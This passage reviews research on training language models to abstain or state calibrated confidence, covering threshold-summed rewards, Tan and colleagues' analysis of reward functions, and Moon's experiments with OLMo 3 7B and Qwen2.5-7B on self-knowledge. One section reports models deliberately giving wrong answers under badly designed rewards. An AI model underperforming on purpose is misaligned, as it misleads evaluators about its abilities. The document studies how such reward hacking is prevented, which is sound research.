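Developers can also train a model to state its confidence and let a separate program compare it with the threshold. A model that states 70% has in effect said that it would answer at every threshold below 70% and abstain at every threshold above it. Adding up He and colleagues' scores over all thresholds gives a reward for a stated confidence of c:

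right answer: c − c²/2  
wrong answer: −c²/2

Doubling this gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. That is one point for being right, minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome. Other researchers had already trained models with this reward, and He and colleagues found that it gave results close to those of their own method. At equal coverage, neither method had consistently fewer errors on the 30-billion-parameter model. The model therefore doesn't seem to use much better information when it decides directly than when it states its confidence as a number.

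The reward must include a point for being right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies rewards that encourage a model to fail. Suppose the reward is only the negative squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the result, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.24 on average if it answers and states 60%. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, it loses nothing. When the grader counts abstentions as errors, the model can get the same result by abstaining with 0% confidence.

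With the extra point for being right, the honest answer has an expected reward of 0.36, and deliberate failure still scores 0. Tan and colleagues prove that rewards built by adding up threshold scores never make deliberate failure the better choice. They also report that models trained with badly designed rewards started to fail on purpose on some questions in practical datasets. An experimenter who later tested such a model might mistake deliberate failure, which training had rewarded, for ignorance. With the three-part reward and a threshold above zero, a deliberate error always scores less than abstaining.

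### Did training release knowledge or teach it?

Training that makes a model much better at declining questions it would get wrong may work by connecting an existing signal of its errors to its decisions. In that case, the untrained model failed to report its limits because it couldn't access the information, misapplied a rule or followed a fixed habit. But the graded answers may instead have taught the model something new about where it fails, in which case the information may have been missing before training.

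Moon compared several ways to make OLMo 3 7B, an open-weight model, follow stated thresholds. One left the model unchanged and used an outside program that gave the model's answer only if its P(True), adjusted to match past accuracy, was above the threshold. The adjustment used graded questions but couldn't improve the ranking of the answers, so the grades only determined the P(True) cutoff. At a threshold of 75%, this program scored below zero with 100 graded questions, slightly above zero with 200, and 0.036 points per question with all 2,540. OLMo 3 therefore had some usable information about its errors before any training.

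Moon then tried to train the model to follow the rule, fine-tuning a small set of added weights on example replies to 2,276 trivia questions instead of using rewards. When the prompt stated a threshold, the example reply was an answer if the adjusted P(True) was above the threshold and "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and a later version with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table gives the share of 1,000 new questions each version answered, and the share it would have answered if it had followed the rule used to write its training examples.

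| Threshold | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| Following the rule | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, which no sensible rule would produce. It seems to have learned a separate response to each of two phrases, and it almost always declined when given the 90% phrase. The second version answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds absent from its training, and it scored better than declining every question would have at 40% and 60%. But it did not do so at 75%, and it failed the test Moon had set in advance for agreement with the training rule. It also saw 50% more examples than the first version, so the improvement may come from more thresholds or from more training.

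Neither version stayed cautious when the wording changed slightly. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share answered at 75% from 1% to about 93% in the first version, and from about 6% to 93% in the second. Training had changed how these models responded to a particular kind of prompt, so a cautious score under that prompt is weak evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

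To find out what the first version had learned, Moon repeated the training with labels from another model, Qwen2.5-7B. The number of questions to answer at each threshold stayed the same, but Qwen's P(True) determined which ones. A model can learn from these labels which questions are generally hard, but nothing specific to OLMo 3. They worked as well as OLMo 3's own labels, so Moon concluded that the model had learned question difficulty, not self-knowledge. The test may have missed a small advantage from OLMo 3's own labels, though, because the model answered only 1% of questions at the 75% threshold.

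The same comparison gave a different result on Qwen2.5-7B. Its own labels selected questions better than OLMo 3's did, by 0.020 on Moon's measure. At the 75% threshold, which was not used in training, it scored 0.088 points per question, compared with −0.054 before training. Moon ran this only once, on 500 questions. The training examples also differed, since Qwen's labels marked 29% of questions to be answered at the 90% threshold, compared with 3% for OLMo 3. The different result may therefore reflect greater self-knowledge in Qwen or just more useful examples.

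If training on a model's own labels works better than training on other labels, this shows that training used something specific to that model, but the training itself could have supplied it. Moon's labels came from the model's own P(True), which makes it somewhat more plausible than with ordinary grades that training brought out something the model already had. But the model could have learned which topics tend to get a low P(True) without using the signal behind it.

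The amount of training helps separate these possibilities. If a model reaches its best selection after a few dozen graded questions, release is more likely, because so few questions can teach it little about individual subjects. Steady improvement over thousands of questions fits teaching better, especially if the model improves only on subjects that appeared in training. Testing on a new subject would also help, since a model that has learned it is bad at football questions should gain nothing on chemistry, whereas a general signal of doubt should carry over.

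If a model behaves sensibly at a threshold it never saw in training, it has probably learned to compare some estimate with the number in the prompt, but it may have had that estimate before training or acquired it during training. He et al. trained on values throughout the range from 0% to 90%, so only their results above 90% test behavior at unseen thresholds, whereas Moon's second version left wider gaps between training thresholds.

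A more direct test would measure the model's P(True) on new questions before any training, then check which of those questions the trained model declines. The experimenter would compare questions that are equally hard for other models. If the trained model declined the ones where its earlier P(True) was low, training would probably have led it to use a signal it already had.
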